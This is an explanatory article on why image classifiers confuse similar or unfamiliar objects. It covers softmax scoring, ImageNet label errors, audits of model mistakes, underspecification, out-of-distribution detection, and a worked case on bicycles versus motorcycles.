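# Recognition failures of image classifiers on similar and unfamiliar objects, and what they show about learned concepts

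## What an image classifier is trained to do, and two accounts of what it learns

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "moped" or "golden retriever". Classifiers sort personal photographs, help doctors read scans and pick out vehicles for driver-assistance systems. Most modern ones are artificial neural networks, which learn categories from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They can be very accurate on photographs similar to their training data, but they also confuse categories that look alike, such as bicycles and motorcycles, and give confident wrong answers about objects unlike any they were trained on. Researchers study these failures partly for safety and partly to investigate whether a network that labels mopeds correctly has learned what a moped is, or only which patterns in a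 picture tend to accompany the word.

### Training and scoring

Training starts from a collection of images, each with one label from a fixed list, the label set. A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each colour at each point. Successive layers of arithmetic turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers, the features. Some features respond to edges, others to textures or wheel-like shapes, and nobody specifies them in advance. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, once for every class, which yields one score per class. If z_k is the score of class k, the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

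p_k = exp(z_k) / sum_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph a score of 4 for moped, 3 for motor scooter and 2 for mountain bike. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 82.1, and dividing each by the sum gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 1, 0 and -1 give the same percentages, because subtracting 3 from every score divides each exponential and their sum by the same factor, exp(3). The percentages show which class fits best, and by what margin, but not whether any class fits well. Even a photograph of a teapot, which belongs to none of the classes, would receive three percentages adding up to 100.

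During training, an algorithm compares the percentages with the label and calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the share assigned to the correct class. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the label is moped and 2.41 if the label is mountain bike. The algorithm then adjusts every weight in the network slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

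The penalty depends only on the share given to the correct class, so it doesn't matter whether the rest went to a similar class or an unrelated one. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that one could reasonably treat mistaking a leopard for a cheetah as a lesser error than mistaking it for an elephant. If all errors count alike, the best possible classifier always picks the most probable label given the image, and this standard doesn't include the reasons a label applies, such as having an engine or pedals.

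### ImageNet

Much of the evidence on recognition failures comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and particularly from the subset its makers used for an annual competition from 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they built this subset in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They chose 1,000 classes from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, so that no class contained another. They found candidate pictures through search engines, with queries in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the named object. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with a single label. The team checked whether the named object was present in 1,500 test images and found five errors. Later audits that also checked whether other labels fitted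 found many more problems.

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate on this benchmark fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person's error rate is roughly 5%. These are top-5 error rates, which count an answer as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring classes. A network that cannot tell a moped from a motor scooter is therefore not penalised as long as both are in its top five.

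The choice of classes matters as much as their number. ImageNet's official list, *browse synsets*, includes moped, motor scooter, mountain bike, tandem bicycle, tricycle and unicycle, but no plain "bicycle" and no "motorcycle". No label on the list is therefore correct for a racing bicycle or a large touring motorcycle. A classifier that calls the racing bicycle a mountain bike may have chosen the best available label, and the error shows little about what it has learned.

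### Classifiers that work with text

A contrastive image-text model learns from captions instead of a fixed set of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each text. Training makes the lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched pairings within a batch of 32,768 pairs. To classify a photograph, the user supplies class names in a phrase such as "A photo of a moped", and the model picks the name whose list is closest to that of the image. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its training labels, matching an earlier standard network that had used them all. The user can change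 the class names freely, but the model still applies a softmax across them, so each percentage is relative to the other names supplied. Class names can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the lifting machine and the bird that are both called "crane".

A multimodal language model does not need a label set. A vision encoder, which in many published designs is the image half of a contrastive model, converts the picture into features, and a language model uses these and the user's question to produce a text answer. The model can reply "a two-wheeled vehicle", ask for another picture or state that it does not recognise the object, none of which a conventional classifier can do. Its errors are harder to diagnose, because a wrong name may come from features that miss a difference between objects or from a language model that fails to use a difference the features contain.

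### Similar classes, changed conditions and new objects

Fine-grained recognition means telling apart categories that look alike. A classic moped has pedals, while a motor scooter has a flat platform for the feet. The difference is plain from the side but may be invisible from the front. ImageNet's makers deliberately added this kind of difficulty in 2012, when they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. The current set has 120 breeds, whereas an older benchmark had a single "dog" class.

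Two other terms describe how test images can differ from training images. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In semantic shift, the object belongs to no class in the label set. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it rather than label it as a dish. They trace the problem to the closed-world assumption behind most training, which is that the images a system receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training images.

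*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and semantic shift as separate axes, so an image can differ from the training data along one or, like an unknown type of vehicle photographed at night, along both. A classifier should keep giving the same label under covariate shift but give no label under semantic shift. Some authors also count changes in how common each label is as semantic shift.

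The label set determines where one shift ends and the other begins. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) observes that beach and snow are backgrounds in some datasets but classes in the full ImageNet collection. Even the 1,000-class list includes "seashore". In a photograph of a dog on a beach, the sand is an irrelevant cue if the label is "dog" but part of what the label describes if it is "seashore".

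### Two accounts of what a network learns

On one account, a successful classifier has formed a robust concept, which means it distinguishes classes by what defines them and still does so when appearance, setting and correlated cues change. On the other, it relies on surface statistics, which are regularities in the images that predict the label in the training data but don't determine whether an object belongs to the class. These accounts are the ends of a scale. In Freiesleben's example, a network that separates sweaters from shoes might use the overall shape, which defines the classes; cues that people also use, such as shoelaces; the fine texture of knitwear, which is a reliable sign of a sweater but one that people tend to ignore; or an accident of the dataset, such as a background colour.

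Knitted texture and background colour are both surface statistics, but they fail in different circumstances. The texture still predicts sweaters in most new photographs, and misleads the network only when a sweater is smooth or a shoe is knitted. The background colour is a spurious correlation, and fails when the shoes are photographed against a different colour. One network can use several kinds of features at once. Freiesleben draws here on 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, which indicated that networks learn some features that people recognise and others that are predictive but mean nothing to people.

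Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to having a concept. Freiesleben describes what concepts do rather than defining them. On this account, someone who has a concept can decide, more or less competently, whether it applies to an object, and can carry out tasks that depend on it. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

Freiesleben finds evidence on both sides. Developers routinely reuse a trained network for a new task with little extra data, which would not work if its features were specific to the first dataset. This shows that the features are general, but not that they are the ones people use. More direct evidence comes from shifting a network's internal activity in the direction associated with, say, "red", which changes how it classifies fire engines. Freiesleben acknowledges that if basketballs are the only orange things in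 the example pictures, the direction labelled "basketball" may really stand for "orange". Adversarial examples are evidence on the other side. These are images with alterations too slight for people to notice that still change the network's answer, for example from "panda" to "gibbon". A system that relied on human concepts alone would not make that mistake. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

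He is more sceptical of the claim, which he associates above all with Olah and colleagues, that single units in a network each store one concept. He holds that a unit represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and removing it harms performance on tasks that depend on the concept. In one prominent study, a unit counted as matching a concept if the image region it responded to overlapped by as little as 4% with the region people had marked. A follow-up found that removing such units lowered performance on the related class by only about 8% on average. If he is right, the lack of a recognisable "moped unit" is not evidence that a network lacks the concept, which may be spread over many units.

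Boge, another philosopher whom Freiesleben discusses, denies that networks have concepts. He thinks they develop proxies, which function as concepts in certain contexts but capture neither a concept's meaning nor its relations to other concepts. The disagreement is partly about how much a network must learn to count as having a concept. Experiments with images can test whether a network applies a category competently, but when its only output is a label, they can hardly test whether it has learned how mopeds relate to driving licences.

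### Why test accuracy cannot decide between the accounts

If every moped in a training set stands on asphalt and every mountain bike on a forest track, the rule "it has an engine" sorts the photographs perfectly, and so does the rule "the ground is grey". Testing on held-out photographs from the same source won't distinguish the two rules, because both classify them all correctly.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare such a procedure to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. A good rule may well be among the solutions, but the procedure does not favour it over the others.

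To show that this happens in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which affects things like the starting weights. They performed almost identically on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones.

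The team also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. The ObjectNet figure may be high partly because accuracy there was only 26%, and networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers. The copies differed little in accuracy on ObjectNet too, although a statistical test found larger differences than randomly scattered errors would produce. A bigger network, pre-trained on a much larger collection, scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 52% on ObjectNet, and pairs of its copies still disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet images. In these 2020 results, more data and a larger model reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it.

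A classifier can also learn surface statistics because a misleading cue improves prediction on the training source. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, using the example of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks. The marks recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on information absent from the picture, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs had to use them. More photographs from the same clinics would only have strengthened this reliance. When the training procedure is underspecified, however, a second network of the same design might have different weaknesses, so a failure in one need not appear in the other.

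### Four tests

Accuracy on familiar data cannot show which account is correct, so researchers have to test cases where the two accounts predict different results. Four such tests follow from the definitions.

| Test | Expected with a robust concept | Expected with surface statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Change an irrelevant cue: move a moped from a street to a beach | The answer stays the same | The answer changes if the lost cue predicted the label in training |
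| Change the defining feature: fit a mountain bike with a small engine | The answer changes | The answer stays the same while the familiar textures and setting remain |
| Show an object that belongs to no class: a wheelchair | The system rejects it | The system gives a confident label if the object shares textures or parts with a known class |
| Compare errors with those of people | Errors occur mostly where people also hesitate | Many errors are ones that people would not make |

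D'Amour and colleagues call the tests that change a cue or a defining feature contrastive evaluations, because the experimenter compares the network's answers to matched versions of one image. This comparison can locate the cue responsible, but an average score on a set of unusual photographs cannot. The two changes are most informative together, since a network that always answered "moped" would pass the beach test, and only the altered mountain bike would show that it does this. Editing a picture can also leave traces, such as a blurred outline around the pasted engine, and the network may be responding to those.

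Failures to reject unfamiliar objects are harder to interpret, because a conventional classifier has no output that means "none of these". Researchers have to add one, usually by computing a score from the network's outputs or features and rejecting the image if the score falls below a threshold. A failure may therefore come from a poor choice of score, even if the features separate wheelchairs from mountain bikes quite well.

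Comparison with people gives the weakest evidence of the four. People use surface cues too, and a classifier that mistakes a moped for a scooter may do so because the two look so alike. A network could also rely on the defining features of a class but process them very differently from people, and its few mistakes would then look strange to us.

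## Audits of the mistakes that remain on ordinary photographs

The simplest way to study a classifier's failures is to look at the ordinary photographs it gets wrong. The best networks now make so few mistakes on ImageNet that a small group of people can decide what kind of mistake each one is and how serious it is. The main difficulty is that many apparent mistakes are correct answers, so an auditor has to check the label before counting an answer as wrong.

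### Checking the label first

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show several things. In an example from *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a picture contains an ox, a barn and a fence, but only "ox" counts as correct. The choice of label is often arbitrary. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the label typically depends on the search query that retrieved the picture, and it often doesn't match the most prominent object. Other labels are plainly wrong, and some classes overlap. For example, the class "tusker" means any animal with tusks, so a photograph of an African elephant can fit two labels.

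Multi-label accuracy reduces these problems by accepting any class that reviewers judged correct. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, produced the labels by reviewing every prediction that 72 models made on 40,000 photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set and ImageNetV2, a later collection built by the same method. The calculation excludes problematic photographs and averages the accuracies of the individual classes.

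In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reassessed the whole validation set using six networks. Human raters judged the photographs on which the networks disagreed, and the team dropped 3,163 on which the raters could not agree. The best models of the time had an error rate of about 11% by the original labels and 9% by the new ones, known as ReaL. The team then showed raters some of the predictions still counted as mistakes and asked whether each was a clear mistake, not a mistake or undecidable. Raters chose "not a mistake" much more often for predictions that were wrong by the original labels than for those that were wrong by ReaL. They also found a fair number undecidable.

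Classifiers have lower top-1 accuracy on photographs with several objects, but those objects are not necessarily harder to recognise. Peychev and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tsipras and colleagues, who relabelled 10,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy was 10% lower on photographs with several objects than on those with one, but multi-label accuracy was the same on both. The study also indicated that accurate networks exploit patterns in ImageNet's labelling. When two classes fit a picture equally well, these networks tend to pick the one ImageNet uses. This raises their top-1 accuracy but does not mean they recognise the objects any better.

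Estimates of how many labels are outright wrong depend on the method. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, asked crowd workers to check them, and estimated that just over 5.8% of the labels in the validation set were wrong. This figure leaves out any errors the algorithm did not flag.

### The panel audit of 2022

The main audit of this kind is *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022). A panel of five people reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a network with 3 billion weights made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs under multi-label scoring. In 298 of these cases, the network's answer was correct, the picture was ambiguous or the original label was faulty. The other 378 were real mistakes, slightly under 2% of the photographs, and the panel sorted them into four types.

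| Type of mistake | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the network picks a similar class | 242 | 64.0% | A wall clock, classified as a sundial |
| Similar object outside the label set: ImageNet has no class for the object, and the network picks a related one | 54 | 14.3% | A chinchilla, classified as a hamster |
| Spurious correlation: the network picks a class that often accompanies what is in the picture | 52 | 13.8% | A desk scene, classified as a desktop computer |
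| Untypical example: the object belongs to its class but looks unusual | 30 | 7.9% | A whistle, classified as perfume |

The whistle is an illustration that Peychev and colleagues give for this type.

The panel also judged 154 of the mistakes (40.7%) to be major, meaning that they were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. The three types other than fine-grained account for only 136 mistakes, so at least 18 of the fine-grained confusions must have been major. People can easily tell apart some classes that belong to the same family, such as clocks and sundials.

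The confusions were scattered over many pairs of classes, and few pairs occurred more than twice, so no short list of look-alikes accounted for most of the errors. However, the audit's 20,000 photographs covered 1,000 classes, or about 20 photographs per class. If a network mistook one moped in ten for a motor scooter, the audit would contain about two such mistakes, hardly enough to notice. Finding out how a network handles a particular pair takes many more photographs of those two classes.

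A fine-grained error is also ambiguous evidence about what the network has learned. A network that labels a wall clock "sundial" has identified the right family, which suggests that it has learned something general about instruments that tell the time. But similar classes also share textures, shapes and settings, so a network that relied on surface statistics would confuse them too.

### Comparison with trained people

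Shankar and colleagues trained five people on the 1,000 classes and tested them on the same task as the networks. In 2020 only the latest networks matched the best of the five. On the 590 classes of objects rather than organisms, people were still 4% more accurate than the best network, and 11% more accurate on ImageNetV2. People did equally well on both collections, but every network did worse on ImageNetV2.

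By 2022 the gap on objects had almost closed. Vasudevan and colleagues also audited Greedy Soups, a network made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies. It scored 98.8% on objects, compared with 99.0% for the best person, a difference so small that other photographs could easily reverse it. Its overall multi-label accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for the best person and 97.8% for the 3-billion-weight network. Its overall advantage over the person therefore came from the organisms, where a person has to tell the many dog breeds apart, among other things.

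The team collected 68 photographs on which leading networks had made major mistakes into a test set called ImageNet-M. A good classifier should get nearly all of them right, but the best score in 2022 was 42 out of 68 (62%), by a fine-tuned version of an image-text model called CoCa. With so few photographs, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 50% to 73%. Networks whose mistakes were used to select the photographs also score badly because of that selection. ImageNet-M can be used to test whether a later network has overcome these particular failures, but not to measure how often networks fail in general, and a score from 2022 is not evidence of how current models perform.

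### Sorting mistakes with a program

A panel audit is slow, and two reviewers may classify the same mistake differently. Peychev and colleagues therefore wrote a program that sorts mistakes into nearly the same categories as the panel's, and applied it to the mistakes of 962 models. The program checks explanations from mildest to most serious and stops at the first one that fits.

1. **Overlapping classes.** The program accepts an answer that means the same as the label or includes it. "Tusker" is acceptable for a picture labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse, because a tusker might be a boar.
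2. **Another object in the picture.** It accepts any class on the photograph's multi-label list. The remaining steps deal only with answers that are still wrong.
3. **Similar class.** The team sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups, according to whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse them. If the answer and a correct label are in the same group, the mistake is fine-grained.
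4. **Similar object outside the label set.** The program uses CLIP to find the ten training images that look most like the photograph. If any of them belongs to the same group as the network's answer, the picture probably contains something of that kind. CLIP then compares the photograph with related names from WordNet, and if the best match is not an ImageNet class, the program puts the mistake in this category.
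5. **Untypical example.** The program looks the photograph up in the panel's list of unusual objects.
6. **Spurious correlation.** The team extracted from the ReaL labels 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in more than one photograph and are not in the same group. If the answer and a correct label form such a pair, the program attributes the mistake to spurious correlation. An example is a picture of a ski mask and a mountain, in which a network saw skis.

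Peychev and colleagues call whatever remains a model failure, and regard it as the most serious kind of mistake.

One of their examples for the fourth step is a photograph labeled "suit" that a network classified as a tandem bicycle. Several of the most similar training images showed cycles, and the names that CLIP matched best were "safety bicycle", "ordinary bicycle", "velocipede" and "bicycle". ImageNet has none of these classes, so the program attributed the mistake to the gap in the label set.

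The results depend heavily on how the classes are grouped, and some of the mistakes that the program labels fine-grained would seem bizarre to most people. One group includes both mopeds and unicycles, so mistaking a unicycle for a motor scooter counts as no worse than mistaking a moped for one. Another group, called "stick", has 26 classes, including paintbrushes, skis and turnstiles.

### Organisms, artefacts and rising accuracy

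Peychev and colleagues found different patterns of error for the 410 classes of organisms and the 522 classes of artefacts. Fine-grained confusions made up as much as 88% of a model's multi-label errors on organisms, but at most 50% on artefacts. Artefacts had more errors involving objects outside the label set and more that the program attributed to spurious correlation. For the best models, spurious correlation reached 15% of errors on artefacts. The team suspects that ImageNet's classes cover the organisms in its photographs much more completely than the artefacts, and that pictures of artefacts are often cluttered with objects that have no corresponding label.

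More accurate models also tend to make milder mistakes. The number of unexplained failures fell faster than the total number of errors. For artefacts, this decline was slow at first and became roughly three times as fast once a model passed about 93% multi-label accuracy. For the best models, the program could explain up to 85% of multi-label errors. Accuracy scores therefore understate how much models have improved, at least if one accepts the team's ranking of errors by severity.

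Among models of equal accuracy, those trained on more data had fewer unexplained failures and more fine-grained errors. Peychev and colleagues suggest that more data gives a network better features, so it can recognise the general kind of object in a difficult photograph even when it misses the exact class. This would fit the idea that networks learn broad categories more robustly than narrow ones. However, the study compares existing models, and those trained on more data may also differ in other ways.

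Untypical examples were the exception, as performance on them did not correlate strongly with overall accuracy. A network that has learned the concept of a whistle should also recognise an odd-looking one, so this is weak evidence that higher accuracy on ordinary photographs does not bring a better grasp of concepts. The evidence is weak because the list contains only 36 photographs and is biased, since it includes only photographs that at least one of the two networks in the panel audit got wrong.

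### Attributing a mistake to a cause

Two of the categories, fine-grained error and similar object outside the label set, mostly describe how the network's answer relates to what is in the picture, so a reviewer can check them by looking. Looking at the photograph is not enough to confirm a "spurious correlation", because that category is a claim about why the network gave its answer.

A comparison between the program and the panel shows how uncertain such claims are. Peychev and colleagues ran the program on the panel's 378 mistakes. It left 62 unexplained and assigned 231 of the other 316, or 73%, to the same category as the panel. But of the 52 mistakes that the panel attributed to spurious correlation, the program put only 7 in that category. It put another 22 in one of the two similarity categories, which may reflect its rule of choosing the mildest explanation. It left the remaining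 23 unexplained because the classes involved were not on its list of pairs that occur together. In total, the program attributed 31 mistakes to spurious correlation, and the panel had explained 24 of those differently. The results for Greedy Soups were similar, with agreement on 8 of the 32 mistakes that the panel attributed to spurious correlation.

The panel relied on judgement and the program relied on how often classes occur together, but neither tested what caused the mistakes. When a network labels a picture of a desk "desktop computer", the cause may be the desk or a picture frame that looks like a screen. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove the desk from the picture and see whether the label changes.

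Audits also miss every case in which a misleading cue leads to the right answer, as asphalt might for mopeds. The panel's 13.8% is a share of errors, and the share of answers that depend on such cues could be far larger. Peychev and colleagues leave out cases in which a network fails to recognise an object because something that usually appears with it is missing.

### Relabelling the whole validation set

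The most recent relabelling of ImageNet, by Volkov and colleagues, suggests that about 12% of the original labels in the validation set are wrong, compared with an earlier estimate of 5.8%. Seven trained annotators worked through related classes together, consulted reference photographs and drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. They found that 33.3% of the photographs fit more than one label, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier efforts, and that 3.8% contain nothing from any ImageNet class. The higher multi-label rate is partly due to the relabelling project's original instructions to mark every object they could find.

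Some corrections required investigation. For example, the team traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and so established that the snake was a sidewinder. The two species look almost the same to non-experts. None of the annotators specialises in wildlife, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, left out most wild species for this reason. The annotators also saw suggestions from models, which may have influenced them. A second round of checks is still under way.

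Correcting the labels changed some models' scores much more than others. On photographs with at least one valid label, the multimodal language model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. Although 12% of the labels were corrected, EVA-02 evidently lost about as many points as it gained. The published scores imply that it repeated the old label on at least a third of the roughly 4,150 photographs where the annotators replaced that label with another ImageNet class.

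The most likely explanation is that the training images contain similar labelling errors and the network has learned them. If so, part of its accuracy on ImageNet comes from reproducing the labellers' mistakes, which are an unusual kind of surface statistic. Alternatively, the network may sometimes be right and the new annotators wrong, particularly about species.

### Photographs that every network gets wrong

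Wrong labels are especially common among the photographs that seem hardest to classify. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 supervised classifiers tested got wrong. According to Volkov and colleagues' labels, 61% of those with a definite verdict are mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

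The reason is simple arithmetic. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of all images that every classifier gets wrong, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier gets wrong. The share of wrong labels among the images that remain is then

θ = πc / f

Suppose 11.1% of images are mislabelled, all the classifiers disagree with the label on 3.8% of images, and 61% of those disagreements are on mislabelled images. Then all the classifiers disagree with the label on about 21% of mislabelled images, compared with less than 2% of correctly labelled ones. A stricter selection of failures therefore contains a larger share of labelling errors and a smaller share of difficult objects.

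Wrong labels also affect test sets made up of images that a model misclassified. ImageNet-Hard contains images that a CLIP model got wrong at all 324 zoom settings and positions. Guo found that 32% of its pictures taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. The work is a single-author preprint, and Guo has not yet released the code. The exact figures also depend on which labels one trusts, since for 14% of the validation images, ReaL and the new annotations disagree about whether the original label is right.

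Classifiers still make real mistakes after the labels are checked. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. The models reached 22% accuracy overall and 44% on the 444 images that both relabellings agreed show only the labelled class, which is still poor for clearly labelled photographs of one kind of object. Problems with the labels are less likely to distort the panel audit than studies that count errors automatically, because panel members checked each of the 378 mistakes by hand.

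### What the difficult photographs have in common

Researchers can also describe the photographs, rather than classify the wrong answers, and see which properties go with mistakes. Idrissi and colleagues did this in 2023 with ImageNet-X, a set of annotations that record how ImageNet photographs differ from what is typical of their class in factors such as pose, background, lighting and object size. Researchers can then compare a model's accuracy on objects in an unusual pose, for example, with its overall accuracy, and repeat this for many models. Such comparisons can show where a model is weak, but not always why, because the factors may occur together. A small object, for example, is more likely to have other things around it.

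Volkov and colleagues added similar annotations to their new labels. On the 410 single-label images that show a toy, a drawing or some other likeness of an object, EfficientNetV2, a standard supervised network, was 9.8 percentage points less accurate than on single-label images in general. GPT-5.4 was only 2.3 points less accurate. On the 284 images where annotators had to read text to identify the object, EfficientNetV2's accuracy was 6.7 points lower, while GPT-5.4's was 9.5 points higher. Two systems can thus fail on different photographs because they use different cues, such as the label on a bottle, which helps only a system that can read it.

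The team also cut out each of the 96,051 boxed objects and tested models on the crops. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0%, and the multimodal model Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. The two scores measure different things, so the size of EVA-02's drop doesn't show how much it depends on an object's surroundings. On a whole photograph, the model can name whichever object it recognises best, but the crops include many small objects that it would never have had to name. EVA-02 recovered to 77.8% when the team left out overlapping boxes and enlarged the crops as far as possible without including another boxed object. The improvement may come partly from the extra background and partly from leaving out the most cluttered pictures.

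## Bicycles and motorcycles: one similar pair examined closely

A bicycle moves because its rider turns the pedals, and a motorcycle moves because it has an engine. Most other differences visible in photographs are typical of one or the other but not essential to it. Motorcycles usually have wide tyres, and some have a fairing, a plastic shell that deflects the wind. Their riders often wear full-face helmets, sit with their feet on fixed pegs and travel on main roads. A classifier could label most photographs of the two correctly from these cues without using the engine or the pedals.

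### Where the boundary lies

The definition is clear for a racing bicycle or a large touring motorcycle, but some vehicles meet both halves of it. A classic moped has an engine and pedals. An electric bicycle has a motor that helps the rider, and lawmakers have to decide how much help a bicycle's motor may give. European Union law exempts an electric bicycle from the approval rules for motor vehicles if its motor has a continuous power of at most 250 watts, works only while the rider pedals and cuts out by 25 km/h. US federal product-safety law allows up to 750 watts, provided the motor alone cannot take the vehicle to 20 mph. A 500-watt model can therefore be a bicycle under the American rule and a motor vehicle under the European one. A photograph doesn't show a motor's power rating, so it couldn't settle how to classify such a vehicle.

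Some tricycles have pedals and others have engines, so counting wheels doesn't show whether a tricycle belongs with bicycles or motorcycles. Whether a pedal tricycle counts as a kind of bicycle depends on what the label set is for.

Traffic signs also group these vehicles in more than one way. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß, 2021) lists separate Austrian signs for prohibiting cycles, mopeds and motorcycles, and a fourth that prohibits cycles and mopeds together. If a classifier puts mopeds with bicycles, its grouping may reflect a different convention from the one used in the labels, so a test of whether it has the right concept should use clear cases.

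Because ImageNet has no plain motorcycle class, an ordinary motorcycle is an unknown object for a classifier trained on its 1,000 classes, and "moped" is only the nearest available name. The network may still have learned features that are useful for recognising motorcycles. In *Motorcycle Classification in Urban Scenarios using Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, Espinosa, Velastin and Branch (2018) used AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet, to extract features from street photographs from Medellín. They trained a simple linear classifier on these features, using just 24 images each of motorcycles, cars and street scenery. It labelled 167 of 168 other images correctly, including all 56 motorcycles. AlexNet's features evidently separated motorcycles from cars, although its training on mopeds and motor scooters probably helped.

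### Measured confusions

The experiment in Medellín had no bicycle class, so its 99.4% accuracy does not measure how often a network confuses bicycles with motorcycles. *Vision-based bicycle/motorcycle classification* (Messelodi, Modena and Cattoni, 2007) measured this more directly. Its system classified 96.7% of the bicycles and motorcycles correctly in video of city road junctions. The system handled vehicles differently according to their direction of travel and used features that focused on the wheels. It therefore did well on ordinary traffic with cues that usually differ between the two classes but don't define either.

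Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), studied detectors, which must draw a box around each object as well as name it. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, which has roughly 10,000 photographs from Flickr and 20 labelled classes. For each class with N real objects, they took a detector's N most confident detections and sorted the false ones by type. For motorbikes, 37% of one detector's false detections and 39% of another's fell on other kinds of vehicle, which the study counted as similar objects. Bicycles were apparently the only one of these vehicles to account for at least 10% of the false detections. Badly placed boxes on real motorbikes made up another 30% and 26%, respectively.

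These percentages are shares of the false detections, so they don't show what fraction of bicycles the detectors mistook for motorbikes. The detectors also relied on hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures rather than features learned by a deep network, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. Hoiem and colleagues cite an earlier finding that may still be relevant. Divvala and colleagues found that information about an object's surroundings makes a detector less likely to mistake textured background for an object, but more likely to confuse similar objects. One would expect such confusion between bicycles and motorcycles, since both appear on streets with riders.

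More recent figures come from traffic signs, although these show drawings of vehicles rather than the vehicles themselves. Maletzky and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images of 24 kinds of sign, degraded with effects such as rain, blur and low resolution. They did this separately for the current Austrian pictograms, a proposed new Austrian set and the German set. Moped and cycle signs were among the pairs that the networks confused most often. However, the networks still classified between 97.9% and 98.7% of moped signs correctly, depending on the design, so they mistook at most about 2% for cycle signs. Networks trained and tested only on the most heavily degraded images classified between 89% and 92% of moped signs correctly.

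None of these studies measures well how often a current network mistakes a photograph of a bicycle for one of a motorcycle. Two well-known datasets label the two vehicles separately. For CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes, a full table of a classifier's answers would show how often it confuses them. But the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so many errors could be due to missing detail. For the driving dataset nuScenes, the usual score for each class is average precision, which combines missed objects with false alarms of every kind. A detector could score low on bicycles because it overlooks distant ones, even if it never calls any of them a motorcycle.

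### Two rules that make the same number of mistakes

Even an exact confusion rate would not show what a classifier had learned. In an invented example, classifiers label 500 photographs of bicycles and 500 of motorcycles. The first classifier can judge tyre width correctly from the picture and uses nothing else. It labels anything with tyres wider than 7 cm a motorcycle and everything else a bicycle. Twenty of the bicycles are fat-tyred models, built for sand and snow, and 30 of the motorcycles are light machines with narrow tyres. The classifier gets all 50 wrong and the other 950 right, an accuracy of 95%.

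| | Labelled bicycle | Labelled motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| 500 bicycles | 480 | 20 |
| 500 motorcycles | 30 | 470 |

The second classifier detects an engine or pedals, and is always right when that part of the vehicle is visible. In 50 photographs of each class, the part is blurred or hidden behind a rider's leg, and the classifier picks a class at random. If it picks "motorcycle" 40% of the time, it will on average get 20 of these bicycles and 30 of these motorcycles wrong. With those error counts, its table of results is identical to the first classifier's.

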